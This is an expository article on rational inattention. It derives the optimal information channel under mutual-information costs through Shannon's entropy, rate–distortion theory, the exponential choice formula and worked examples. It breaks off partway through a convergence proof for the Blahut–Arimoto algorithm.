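# Rational inattention with mutual-information costs: how the optimal information channel is found

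## The decision problem and the measure of information

Rational inattention is a theory of how people make decisions when they cannot process all the information available to them. The American economist Christopher Sims developed it in papers from 1998 onwards, and economists now use it to study how firms set prices, how households save, how investors choose portfolios and how employers judge applicants. It starts from the observation that using information takes time and attention, even when obtaining it is free. For example, a shopkeeper can look up every wholesale price each morning but does not have time to think about them all, so he has to choose which to study carefully, which to glance at and which to ignore.

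Working out exactly what a decision-maker should attend to requires a unit of attention. Sims used mutual information, a measure from communication engineering that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to quantify how much a received message reveals about the original. Once information has a cost or an upper limit in those units, deciding what to attend to becomes a maximisation problem. Its solution gives the probability of each action in each possible state of the world.

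### State, signal, action

The review *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) begins with a manager who sets a price. The state x stands for current market conditions, such as demand and input costs. The manager does not see x, but she has a prior p(x), which gives a probability for each possible state. Her action y is the price, and her payoff U(x,y) is the profit from charging y in state x.

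With perfect information the manager would pick the best price y for each market condition x, so y would be a function of x. With noisy information she sets different prices on different days under the same market conditions, so her behaviour is a conditional distribution q(y|x), called the channel. In rational inattention the manager chooses the noise, whereas in many other models of imperfect information the economist fixes it in advance.

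The decision maker first chooses an information strategy, which is a distribution over signals s for each state. She then receives a signal, updates her prior to a posterior by Bayes's rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior. When she chooses the strategy, she already knows how she will respond to each signal. The only restriction on the strategy is that her posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior.

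So she could learn precisely about weak demand and vaguely about strong demand, or learn only whether demand exceeds some threshold. Not every decision-maker has this freedom. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat Sims's example of an oil prospector, who has to drill a test well and cannot choose a less precise, less expensive test instead.

Maćkowiak and colleagues defend the model as a benchmark for decisions that people make repeatedly, against the objection that someone too busy to read a price list is unlikely to solve an optimisation problem about how to read it. A personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day, for example, learns which lines matter. The authors concede that the model fits much less well when a driver must react to a tyre bursting on the car ahead. The prior need not be accurate. Someone with a wrong prior solves the same problem, but her error distorts both what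 she looks at and what she concludes.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured uncertainty by entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum runs over all states. Entropy is zero when one state is certain, and with n states it reaches its maximum, log n, when all are equally likely. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

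An example from Shannon shows what entropy measures. Four letters occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy H is 1.75 bits. If the letters are assigned binary code words of one, two, three and three digits, the average length is also 1.75 digits. Equivalently, someone who asks yes-or-no questions in the best order needs 1.75 questions on average to identify the letter. This average equals the entropy because every question splits the remaining probability in half. In general, the best average number of questions is between H and H + 1.

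Shannon also showed that, up to the choice of unit, only this formula meets three conditions: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it gives the same total whether one learns the outcome at once or in stages. He did not put much weight on this derivation and wrote that the "real justification" of the definition lay in its implications. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that the condition about stages is what distinguishes entropy from other reasonable measures.

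The second quantity is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions a and b over the same outcomes:

D(a‖b) = Σ a(y) log( a(y)/b(y) )

Relative entropy D(a‖b) is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(b/a) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of b/a, which is at most log 1 = 0. Equality holds only when a and b are the same distribution. Relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because D(a‖b) and D(b‖a) generally differ.

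Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy from observing the signal. Writing y for the signal for now, and H(x|y) for the entropy of the posterior averaged over signals,

I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y).

A single signal can leave a person more uncertain than before. On average it cannot.

This definition uses posteriors, but the decision maker chooses a channel, so a version in terms of q is more useful. Let g(y) = Σ p(x) q(y|x) be the overall probability of y. Bayes's rule says that p(x|y)/p(x) = q(y|x)/g(y). The fall in entropy is the average of the logarithm of the left-hand ratio, so it is also the average of the logarithm of the right-hand one:

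I(x;y) = Σ p(x) q(y|x) log( q(y|x)/g(y) )

The other standard expressions are rearrangements of this sum. Separating the logarithm into two terms gives H(y) − H(y|x), so the state carries as much information about the signal as the signal carries about the state. Multiplying the top and bottom of the ratio by p(x) gives the joint probability of x and y over the product of their separate probabilities. Mutual information is therefore the relative entropy between the joint distribution and the one that would hold if x and y were independent, so it is never negative, and it is zero only under independence. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) defines mutual information in this form. Splitting the same logarithm into three terms gives H(x) + H(y) − H(x,y), the last of Shannon's three versions.

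Later calculations use the sum in another form, grouped by state. It is the average over x of D(q(·|x)‖g), the divergence of the distribution in state x from the overall distribution g. Replacing g with any other distribution α raises this average by exactly D(g‖α). Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) therefore note in *Modeling information acquisition* that mutual information is the smallest value the average can take over all choices of α, and that α = g attains it.

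When x is continuous, the sums become integrals, and entropy can be negative and depends on the units of x. Measuring prices in cents instead of euros changes H(x) and H(x|y) by the same amount, so their difference, the mutual information, stays the same.

### An 80 per cent accurate signal

When two states are equally likely, the entropy before any signal is 1 bit. A signal that is correct with probability 0.8 in either state leaves a posterior of 0.8 on the state it indicates and 0.2 on the other, with entropy −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.722 bits. The signal therefore carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information. The channel formula gives the same answer. In either state the two signals have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and each has an overall probability of 0.5, so the mutual information is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits.

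| Accuracy of the signal | Bits | Nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.082 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.637 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.693 |

The 99 per cent row is Shannon's own example, a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Its true rate is 919 bits a second. Shannon wrote that one might subtract the expected errors and get 990, but this ignores that the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. The same subtraction would give 500 bits a second for a line that outputs pure noise, since half its symbols are right by chance.

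Each additional point of accuracy requires more information than the last. Raising accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent takes 0.029 bits, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent takes 0.253. The information required per additional point grows without bound as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, so a person with finite stakes and any positive cost of information never chooses a perfect signal in this problem.

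### Dropping the signal

So far the decision maker chooses both a signal and a response to it. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, reduce these to one choice. Their first lemma states that under an optimal strategy each action goes with a single posterior. Suppose two signals with different posteriors both lead to the same action. Merging them means the decision maker learns only that one of the two has occurred. The action was best after each signal separately, so it is still best after the merged one, and her expected payoff does not change. Because entropy is strictly concave, the posterior after the merged signal has more entropy than the two original posteriors have on average. The merged signal therefore carries less information and costs less, so the original strategy was not optimal.

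In the two-state example, a signal might be strong half the time, leaving the decision maker 90 per cent sure of a state, and weak the other half, leaving her 70 per cent sure. She bets on the likelier state either way, so she is right 80 per cent of the time. The signal carries 0.531 bits when it is strong and 0.119 when it is weak, an average of 0.325. If she could not tell strong signals from weak ones, she would be right just as often with only 0.278 bits. The other 0.047 bits are information about how confident to be, which does not change her bet.

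The general principle is the data-processing theorem, which states that I(x;s) is at least I(x;y). Her action depends on the state only through the signal, so the signal and action together carry I(x;s) of information about the state. This total also equals I(x;y) plus the information the signal adds once the action is known, which cannot be negative. The lecture notes in MIT's *Convexity and related notions* give the condition for equality, which is that the signal adds no information about the state once the action is known. In the example, it adds 0.047 bits.

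Conversely, any channel from states to actions is available to the decision maker, because she can use a signal that names an action. Matějka and McKay conclude that the problem with signals and the problem with state-dependent action probabilities have the same solutions. From here on, q(y|x) is the probability of action y in state x, and g(y) is the action marginal, the overall probability of y.

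The same reduction works for measures other than Shannon's. Bloedel and colleagues make it for any cost that never rises when someone garbles the signal, that is, adds noise unrelated to the state.

### Convexity in the channel

For a fixed prior, mutual information is a convex function of the channel, which means that a mixture of two channels carries no more information than the two carry on average. The proof in MIT's notes uses a coin toss to choose between the channels, the first on heads and the second on tails. Because the coin is independent of the state, an observer who sees both the coin and the action gets the average of the two amounts of information. An observer who sees only the action sees the output of the mixed channel, and he cannot learn more about the state than one who also sees the coin.

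The gap can be large. If the agent uses a perfect channel 60 per cent of the time and guesses at random the other 40, the action is right 80 per cent of the time. An observer who knows which channel was in use gets 0.6 bits on average, compared with 0.278 bits for one who doesn't.

The problem is tractable because it is convex. The expected payoff, Σ p(x) q(y|x) U(x,y), is linear in q, and mutual information is convex in q when p is fixed. If some other channel did better than q, a mixture of the two would therefore also do better than q, however small the other channel's share. So any local optimum is also a global optimum.

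Convexity does not guarantee a unique solution. If two actions give the same payoff in every state, the decision maker can shift probability between them without loss. Convexity also holds only when the prior is fixed. When the channel is fixed instead, mutual information is concave in the prior. Shannon's "channel capacity" comes from this second problem, in which an engineer chooses the input distribution that sends the most information through a given channel. In rational inattention, the capacity κ is an upper limit on how much information the decision maker takes in.

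### A ceiling or a price

The problem has two versions. In the capacity version the decision maker maximises her expected payoff subject to I(x;y) ≤ κ. Sims's 2003 paper used this form. In the cost version, which Matějka and McKay use, she can process as much as she likes at λ per nat, and she maximises

Σ p(x) q(y|x) U(x,y) − λ I(x;y).

A Lagrange multiplier λ links the capacity version of the problem to the cost version. To solve the capacity version, one maximises the expected payoff minus λ times the amount by which information exceeds the ceiling. The ceiling is constant, so this is equivalent to maximising the cost version's objective. The multiplier λ is the extra payoff from one more nat of capacity, and it is zero if the ceiling does not bind.

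A solution of the cost version also solves a capacity version. Suppose the solution uses 0.278 bits. Any channel with a higher payoff and no more information would have beaten it in the cost version, so the solution must be optimal when capacity is limited to 0.278 bits. The converse requires convexity, which ensures that the best attainable payoff is a concave function of the capacity κ.

Suppose a correct guess about the two states gives a payoff of 1 and a wrong one gives 0. By symmetry and convexity, the decision maker loses nothing by using equal accuracy in both states, so the accuracy a alone describes her channel. The information required rises at a rate of ln(a/(1−a)) nats per unit of accuracy, which is ln 4 = 1.386 at 80 per cent accuracy. At that point, payoff therefore rises at a rate of 1/1.386 = 0.721 per nat. A person with a ceiling of 0.278 bits and a person who faces an information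 cost of 0.721 per nat both choose 80 per cent accuracy.

The two people respond differently if the prize doubles. The first person's accuracy stays at 80 per cent, while her multiplier doubles to 1.443. The second acquires more information, 0.677 bits instead of 0.278, and her accuracy rises to 94 per cent. Matějka and McKay prefer a price because it lets people pay more attention when more is at stake. An analyst can distinguish the two versions using data from several problems with different stakes, but not from a single problem.

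The price need not be constant either. If the cost is an increasing convex function of mutual information, the solution is the same as under a constant price equal to the marginal cost at the optimum. *Information Design Possibility Set* (2018) proves a result of this kind for differentiable cost functions.

### Why the unknown is a function

Symmetry reduced the guessing example to a choice of one number, but usually there is no such shortcut. Matějka and McKay describe a commuter who can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. The train's payoff is certain. Each bus is fast or slow with equal probability, and if the two are independent there are four equally likely states. The commuter could use one bit of information to learn exactly whether the red bus is fast and nothing about the blue one, or to get a noisy signal that distinguishes all four states slightly. Both channels convey the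 same amount of information, and which is better depends on the payoffs.

With four states and three actions, a channel has eight free numbers, two for each state. When states and actions are continuous, the channel specifies a probability distribution over actions for each state x, so the unknown q(y|x) is a function of two variables. An economist who assumes that the signal equals the state plus normal noise only has to find the variance, but this problem also requires finding the shape of the noise.

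The action probabilities must add to 1 in every state, so each state has its own Lagrange multiplier in addition to λ. The states can't be solved separately because they share the marginal g(y). Raising the probability of an action in one state raises its overall probability, which changes how much information that action carries in every other state. In the optimal channel, q(y|x) is proportional to g(y) exp(U(x,y)/λ), where g itself depends on q.

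## Deriving the optimal channel: rate–distortion theory, 1948–1972

This formula comes from telephone engineering. A voice is a continuous signal, so describing it exactly takes infinitely many bits, but a real line carries only a finite number per second. Listeners do not need an exact copy. In the last part of his 1948 paper, Shannon asked how few bits per second would give them a copy within a chosen tolerance.

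Shannon used a function ρ(x,y) to measure how undesirable it is to receive y when the source produced x. It could be the squared error, the absolute error or, for speech, the share of words that a listener gets wrong. He then held the prior p(x) and the average of ρ fixed and looked for the channel q(y|x) with the least mutual information. If the payoff U(x,y) is −ρ(x,y), this is the decision maker's problem with the objective and constraint swapped, since she maximises the average payoff for a given amount of information.

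Shannon called the minimum the rate of the source, and he justified the name by proving that a line can deliver the required quality, or come arbitrarily close to it, if and only if its capacity is at least this rate. The proof relies on encoding long stretches of the signal together. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, offers the theorem as a reason for economists to use mutual information. If the same decision comes up n times, and one message of nR bits describes all n states, then R bits per decision achieve Shannon's limit as n grows. This argument is weaker for someone who decides once, because she has no long run of states to encode together.

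Shannon solved the minimisation in a few lines with Lagrange multipliers, and found that the probability of an original x, given the copy y, contains a factor that falls exponentially as ρ(x,y) rises. He thought the result hard to evaluate in particular cases and wrote that such formal solutions "seem to be of little value". He worked out only one case, white noise with squared error. In 1959 he returned to the problem for sources with a finite alphabet in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source with a Fidelity Criterion*, where he named the curve of least information against average damage the rate–distortion function. Matějka and McKay credit that paper with the formula economists call the logit, for the case in which all the options look alike beforehand.

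Engineers still use the version with a penalty on the rate. In *Rate Distortion Theory*, a set of lecture slides on image and video compression, Girod calls the constrained problems "often unwieldy" and instead minimises distortion plus λ times the rate. This substitution requires a convex rate–distortion curve, for the same reason that the capacity and cost versions of the decision problem match only under convexity.

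### The value of information

Ruslan Stratonovich, a physicist at Moscow State University, posed the problem for a decision maker in a 1965 paper in Russian, *On the Value of Information*. He developed the idea with his students, mainly B. A. Grishanin, and Soviet Radio published an abridged version of his book on it in 1975. An English edition, *Theory of Information and its Value* (Stratonovich, 2020), appeared after his death.

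Stratonovich defined the value of an amount of information I as the highest expected payoff a person can reach with at most I, minus the highest she can reach with none. This problem is the capacity version of rational inattention, and *The Value of Information and Circular Settings* (Behringer and Belavkin, 2023) restates it in the language of economics. According to *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014), Stratonovich and Grishanin also studied the lowest expected payoff under the same limit.

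A value defined in this way is never negative, and it is concave in I, so each extra bit is worth no more than the one before. Other definitions do not guarantee this. Behringer and Belavkin contrast this concavity with the concern of Radner and Stiglitz (1984) that information can have increasing returns. For example, suppose a person thinks state A has probability 0.6 and state B 0.4, and she wins 1 for guessing the state correctly. A signal that is right 55 per cent of the time in either state is worthless to her, because A remains likelier even after the signal indicates B. A somewhat more accurate signal of the same kind has value, so returns increase at first. If she can design the channel, she can choose a signal that rarely indicates B but makes B the likelier state when it does, so even a very small amount of information is worth something.

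Stratonovich drew a close analogy with statistical thermodynamics. In his solution, the Lagrange multiplier on information corresponds to temperature and the average cost to average energy, and he argued that one could write "temperature" in information theory without quotation marks. The analogy rests on shared mathematics, since in physics the probabilities of a gas's states come from maximising entropy at a fixed average energy, which also leads to an exponential formula.

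### The Lagrangian

Suppose that states and actions are both continuous. With a finite list of either, each integral below becomes a sum. The decision maker chooses q(y|x) to maximise

∫∫ p(x) q(y|x) U(x,y) dy dx − λ ∫∫ p(x) q(y|x) ln( q(y|x)/g(y) ) dy dx,

where g(y) = ∫ p(x) q(y|x) dx. The multipliers that make her action probabilities add to 1 in each state form a function μ(x). Weighting it by the prior keeps the algebra tidy. The Lagrangian is the objective minus

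∫ p(x) μ(x) [ ∫ q(y|x) dy − 1 ] dx.

At the best channel, a small change to the channel leaves the Lagrangian unchanged to first order. Such a change replaces q(y|x) with q(y|x) + εh(x,y), where h is any function and ε is a small number. The marginal g(y) then changes by εη(y), where η(y) = ∫ p(x) h(x,y) dx. The expected payoff changes by ε ∫∫ p h U dy dx, and the normalisation term by ε ∫∫ p μ h dy dx.

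Mutual information is harder, because the channel enters it in three places.

| Where the channel enters | Change in mutual information per unit of ε |
| --- | --- |
| The weight q outside the logarithm | ∫∫ p h ln(q/g) dy dx |
| The q inside the logarithm | ∫∫ p q (h/q) dy dx = ∫∫ p h dy dx |
| The g inside the logarithm | −∫∫ p q (η/g) dy dx = −∫ η dy = −∫∫ p h dy dx |

In the bottom row, integrating p(x)q(y|x) over states gives g(y), which cancels the g(y) in the denominator. The result is minus the entry above it, so the two changes inside the logarithm cancel, leaving only the change in the weight.

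This removes the difficulty that the states share g. A change in one state still affects the others through g, but to first order these effects sum to zero. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, calls this cancellation "a minor miracle" and traces it to the logarithm in Shannon's measure.

The minimum property of mutual information gives another explanation. Using a distribution α in place of g overstates the information by D(g‖α), which is smallest at α = g, so a small error has only a second-order effect. If g is (0.7, 0.3), using (0.71, 0.29) overstates the information by 0.00024 nats and using (0.72, 0.28) by 0.00098 nats, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the effect. The decision maker can therefore treat g as fixed when she considers a small change in one state.

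### The exponential formula

Collecting the terms, the Lagrangian changes by ε times

∫∫ p(x) h(x,y) [ U(x,y) − λ ln( q(y|x)/g(y) ) − μ(x) ] dy dx.

This has to be zero for every h, so the square bracket must be zero wherever q is positive. Solving for q gives q(y|x) = g(y) exp( (U(x,y) − μ(x))/λ ). Since these probabilities add to 1, exp(μ(x)/λ) must equal

Z(x) = ∫ g(y) exp( U(x,y)/λ ) dy,

and the optimal channel is

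q(y|x) = g(y) exp( U(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x).

The condition in the bracket means that, in each state, every action in use has the same payoff net of information cost, equal to μ(x) = λ ln Z(x). An action's information cost is λ times the logarithm of q(y|x)/g(y), the ratio of its probability in that state to its overall probability. If one action had a higher net payoff than another, she could gain by shifting probability towards it.

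Adding a constant to the payoffs of all actions in one state multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so behaviour does not change. An action with a positive overall probability has a positive probability in every state, however bad it is there, as long as its payoff is finite. As λ falls towards zero, the choice probabilities concentrate on the best action in each state. As λ rises, payoffs affect her choice less, and once λ is high enough she learns nothing and takes the action with the best expected payoff under the prior.

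Physicists call Z(x) the partition function. If g is held fixed, the first derivative of ln Z(x) with respect to 1/λ is the expected payoff in state x, and the second derivative is the variance of the payoff in that state, as Engh states.

This calculation is slightly informal when actions are continuous, because a single action usually has probability zero. Engh avoids the problem by mixing the whole channel with another, with weights 1 − ε and ε. The mixture is always a valid channel, and the result is the same formula, with the condition holding for all actions except a set chosen with probability zero.

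### Actions that she does not use

The formula gives q in terms of g, but g is itself an average of q. Averaging both sides over states gives

g(y) = g(y) ∫ p(x) exp( U(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x) dx.

The integral must equal 1 if g(y) is positive, but if g(y) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 and does not restrict the integral. False solutions can therefore satisfy the equation. Dean points out that choosing any one action with certainty satisfies the exponential formula, however bad that action is.

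To rule these out, we must check whether the decision maker would gain by starting to take an action y₀ that she currently never takes. Let her take y₀ with probability εr(x) in state x, where r(x) averages 1 over the states, so that the action's overall probability is ε. She lowers the probabilities of her other actions in proportion to their current values.

The new action is r(x) times as likely in state x as it is overall, so each unit of probability that she moves there earns U(x,y₀) − λ ln r(x). It gives up λ ln Z(x), the common net payoff of the actions already in use. To first order, her total gain is

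ελ ∫ p(x) r(x) ln( w(x)/r(x) ) dx, with w(x) = exp( U(x,y₀)/λ ) / Z(x).

She also chooses the states in which to use y₀, so she can optimise r(x). Because the logarithm is concave, the integral is at most ln ∫ p(x) w(x) dx, and she reaches this bound by making r(x) proportional to w(x). She therefore introduces y₀ mainly in states where it does well relative to what she already gets there. Her largest possible gain per unit of probability is λ times the logarithm of the average of w(x), which is positive only if that average exceeds 1.

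This gives the support condition. At the optimum,

∫ p(x) exp( U(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x) dx ≤ 1 for every action y, with equality for the actions in use.

Engh interprets the logarithm of the left-hand side as the marginal gain from moving probability to an action. At the optimum it is zero for the actions in the consideration set and zero or negative for the rest.

Shannon's 1948 solution includes the equality condition but not the inequality. His posterior is B(x) exp(−ρ(x,y)/λ), where B(x) is p(x)/Z(x) in the present notation, and he required its integral over x to equal 1 at every y. This is correct only if the optimal channel uses every y or the unused ones also satisfy the equality. He then concluded that B(x) is constant when ρ depends only on the difference between x and y, which fails if the integral is below 1 at some y.

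### Choosing the marginal alone

Once g is known, the exponential formula gives the rest of the channel, so the problem can be written with g as the only unknown. To do this, replace g inside the logarithm with an arbitrary distribution α, which the decision maker also chooses:

∫∫ p(x) q(y|x) U(x,y) dy dx − λ ∫ p(x) D( q(·|x)‖α ) dx.

For a given q, the best α is the true marginal, because it makes the average divergence as small as possible. Maximising over both q and α is therefore the same as the original problem. But one can also maximise over q first. With α fixed, the states separate, and in each state

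∫ q(y|x) U(x,y) dy − λ D( q(·|x)‖α ) = λ ln Z(x) − λ D( q(·|x)‖q*(·|x) ),

where Z(x) uses α in place of g and q* is the channel that the exponential formula gives for α. The last divergence is never negative and is zero when q = q*, so the best attainable value in state x is λ ln Z(x). What remains is to maximise

λ ∫ p(x) ln [ ∫ g(y) exp( U(x,y)/λ ) dy ] dx

over the single distribution g. This is the reduced problem. For the commuter with four states and three ways to travel, it has two free numbers, compared with eight in the full channel. Alternating between the best q for a given α and the best α for a given q leads to the algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto published in 1972.

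Matějka and McKay proved the equivalence for a finite menu of actions, and Engh extends it to almost any set of actions by splitting the problem differently. The decision maker first finds the best channel whose marginal is exactly a given g, and then chooses g. The first step is a problem that Erwin Schrödinger studied in 1931, finding the most likely random process that leads from one distribution to another. Mathematicians have recently developed its theory in detail. Engh also shows that an optimum exists if the set of actions is compact, such as all prices from 0 to 10 including both ends, and if the payoff from the limit of a sequence of actions is never lower than any value that the payoffs along the sequence approach.

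### Why the conditions are sufficient

The reduced objective is concave in g, because Z(x) is linear in g and the logarithm is concave. A marginal that no small change can improve is therefore a global optimum. It is also possible to show directly that the support condition is enough. Suppose g satisfies it, with normalising factor Z(x), and let g′ be any other marginal, with factor Z′(x). Then

∫ p ln Z′ dx − ∫ p ln Z dx = ∫ p ln( Z′/Z ) dx ≤ ln ∫ p ( Z′/Z ) dx.

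By the definition of Z′, the last integral equals

∫ g′(y) [ ∫ p(x) exp( U(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x) dx ] dy.

The square bracket is the left-hand side of the support condition, so it is at most 1 for every action. Its average under g′ is therefore at most 1, and the logarithm is at most zero, so g′ cannot do better than g. This step requires the inequality to hold for actions that g does not use, because g′ may use them.

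The two marginals tie only if Z′(x) = Z(x) in every state, so all optimal marginals have the same Z(x). The posterior after action y is p(x) exp(U(x,y)/λ)/Z(x), which depends on g only through Z(x), so it is unique too. Optimal strategies can therefore differ in how often the decision maker takes each action, but not in her beliefs when she takes it.

### Guessing the state

The earlier example had two equally likely states, so we could find the answer by symmetry. Now suppose state A has probability 0.6 and state B has probability 0.4. A correct guess has a payoff of 1 and a wrong guess has a payoff of 0. The information cost λ is 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.910 per nat, so exp(1/λ) = 3.

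Let g be the overall probability of guessing A. The normalising factors are

Z(A) = 3g + (1 − g) = 1 + 2g and Z(B) = g + 3(1 − g) = 3 − 2g.

The reduced problem is to maximise 0.6 ln(1 + 2g) + 0.4 ln(3 − 2g). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.2/(1 + 2g) = 0.8/(3 − 2g), so g = 0.7, Z(A) = 2.4 and Z(B) = 1.6. The exponential formula then gives her accuracy in each state:

- in state A she guesses correctly with probability 0.7 × 3/2.4 = 0.875;
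- in state B she guesses correctly with probability 0.3 × 3/1.6 = 0.5625.

Her average probability of guessing A equals g, since 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.4375 = 0.7. The support condition also holds for both guesses. For A, the sum is 0.6 × 3/2.4 + 0.4 × 1/1.6 = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and for B it is 0.6 × 1/2.4 + 0.4 × 3/1.6 = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

When she guesses A, the probability that the state is A is 0.6 × 0.875/0.7 = 0.75. When she guesses B, it is 0.6 × 0.125/0.3 = 0.25. So she is 75 per cent sure of either guess, although she is much more accurate in state A than in state B. She makes most of her mistakes in state B, which she initially thought less likely.

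Her channel carries 0.160 bits, or 0.111 nats, at a cost of 0.101. She wins 0.75 on average, which leaves 0.649 after the cost, compared with 0.6 for always guessing A. The reduced objective gives the same value, 0.910 × (0.6 ln 2.4 + 0.4 ln 1.6) = 0.649.

The value g = 1, where she always guesses A, also satisfies the formula, but it is not optimal. It gives Z(A) = 3 and Z(B) = 1, so the average for the unused guess B is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3/1 = 1.4. Because this is above 1, she should sometimes guess B. Always guessing B is not optimal either, since the average for the unused guess A is then 1.93, which is even further above 1.

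Changing the prior shows when she stops learning. If she uses both guesses, her posteriors on A are 0.75 and 0.25 whatever the prior. These must average to the prior p, so 0.75g + 0.25(1 − g) = p, which gives g = 2p − 0.5.

| Prior on A | Overall probability of guessing A | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.189 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.5625 | 0.160 |
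| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.964 | 0.250 | 0.070 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a prior of 0.75 she always guesses A and learns nothing. The support condition gives the same cut-off, since with g = 1 the average for guess B is p/3 + 3(1 − p), which is at most 1 exactly when p is at least 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, she is right 75 per cent of the time whatever the prior, and a stronger prior only reduces the information she needs. Her accuracy stays the same because the old posteriors remain optimal if they can still average to the new prior, a property Dean calls locally invariant posteriors.

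The price λ also has a cut-off. With the prior at 0.6, she learns nothing if exp(1/λ) is 1.5 or less, which means λ is at least 2.47 per nat. This cut-off is also the value, per nat, of the first small amount of information.

### Eight points on a circle

Stratonovich's own example from 1965 has more actions, but its symmetry makes g easy to find. Behringer and Belavkin present it as a taxi driver's problem on a circular road with eight equally spaced stops. A passenger appears at one of them, each with probability 1/8. The driver chooses a stop to wait at, and her loss is the distance to the passenger by the shorter way round, from 0 to 4 units. Without information she drives 2 units on average, wherever she waits.

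Suppose first that she can buy answers to yes-or-no questions that divide the circle into equal arcs. One bit tells her which half the passenger is in, and she drives 1 unit on average. With two bits she knows the quarter and drives 0.5 units on average, and with three she knows the exact stop. Stratonovich named this kind of information after Ralph Hartley, who proposed a logarithmic measure of information in 1928.

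If she can choose any channel, the answer comes from the exponential formula. Rotating an optimal marginal around the circle gives another optimal one, and because the reduced objective is concave, their average is optimal as well. So she can wait at each stop equally often overall. Writing t for exp(−1/λ),

Z = (1 + 2t + 2t² + 2t³ + t⁴)/8

in every state. The remaining step is to adjust λ until the channel carries the permitted amount of information. For one bit this gives t = 0.308, or λ = 0.85. She waits at the passenger's stop 53 per cent of the time, at each neighbouring stop 16 per cent, and further away with rapidly falling probability, which makes her average drive 0.64 units.

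| Bits | Distance saved by learning the arc | Distance saved by the best channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Learning only which half of the circle the passenger is in wastes part of the bit. It always distinguishes the two neighbouring stops on either side of the dividing line, though confusing them would mean a loss of only one unit, and it leaves the two ends of the same half indistinguishable. The best channel makes large errors rarer than small ones, wherever the passenger is.

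A single yes-or-no answer about one passenger cannot implement that channel, so a driver who makes one trip with only that answer cannot achieve the saving of 1.36. Stratonovich proved that the values of the two kinds of information converge for large composite systems. If one long message covers many passengers at one bit each, the average saving can come close to 1.36 per trip.

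## Computing the optimal channel, from 1972 to 2026

Symmetry determined the marginal in the taxi driver example, and the guessing example reduced to one equation in one unknown. Most problems have neither shortcut. The exponential formula gives the channel only once g is known, and g is itself an average of that channel. A seller with 200 possible prices must therefore solve 200 equations together, and some of the solutions do not give the optimal channel.

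Engineers had the same difficulty with rate–distortion functions, which have closed forms only in special cases. Arimoto (1972), in *An algorithm for computing the capacity of arbitrary discrete memoryless channels*, solved the related problem of channel capacity by iteration. A few months later Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, solved both problems. The tutorial *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) describes the two discoveries as independent. Economists use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with payoffs in place of distortion.

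### Alternating between the channel and the marginal

The algorithm uses the earlier form of the objective, with an arbitrary reference distribution α in place of g inside the logarithm:

F(q,α) = Σ p(x) q(y|x) U(x,y) − λ Σ p(x) D( q(·|x)‖α )

Choosing q and α at once is hard, but each has an explicit solution when the other is fixed. For a fixed α, the best channel q is given by the exponential formula with α in place of g, and for a fixed q, the best α is the channel's marginal.

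The algorithm alternates between these two answers. It starts from a marginal g₀ that gives every action a positive probability. At step n it computes Zₙ(x) and the channel qₙ from gₙ, then averages qₙ over states to get the next marginal:

gₙ₊₁(y) = gₙ(y) rₙ(y), where rₙ(y) = Σ p(x) exp( U(x,y)/λ ) / Zₙ(x).

The factor rₙ(y) is the left-hand side of the support condition. An action gains probability if its factor is above 1 and loses probability if it is below 1. Because the update multiplies each action's probability by its factor, an action that starts at zero stays there, so the starting marginal has to give every action positive probability.

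This objective uses the identity that mutual information is the smallest average divergence over all α. Outside computation, Bloedel and colleagues replace D in this identity with other divergences to define a wider family of information costs, and *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) studies a one-parameter version.

### Why it reaches the optimum

Neither half of a step can lower F, since each picks the best response to the other half. The exact gain from one full step is

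λ D( gₙ₊₁‖gₙ ) + λ Σ p(x) D( qₙ(·|x)‖qₙ₊₁(·|x) ),

where the first term comes from updating the marginal and the second from updating the channel. Both are zero only when the marginal has stopped changing.

An objective that never falls could still stall below the maximum. To rule this out, let g* be an optimal marginal with normalising factor Z*(x), and measure how far gₙ is from it by D(g*‖gₙ). One step reduces this divergence by Σ g*(y) ln rₙ(y). For an action in use, rₙ(y) is the average of Z*(x)/Zₙ(x) under the optimal posterior after y. The logarithm is concave, so ln rₙ(y) is at least the posterior average of ln(Z*(x)/Zₙ(x)). Averaging over actions turns the posteriors back into the prior, which gives

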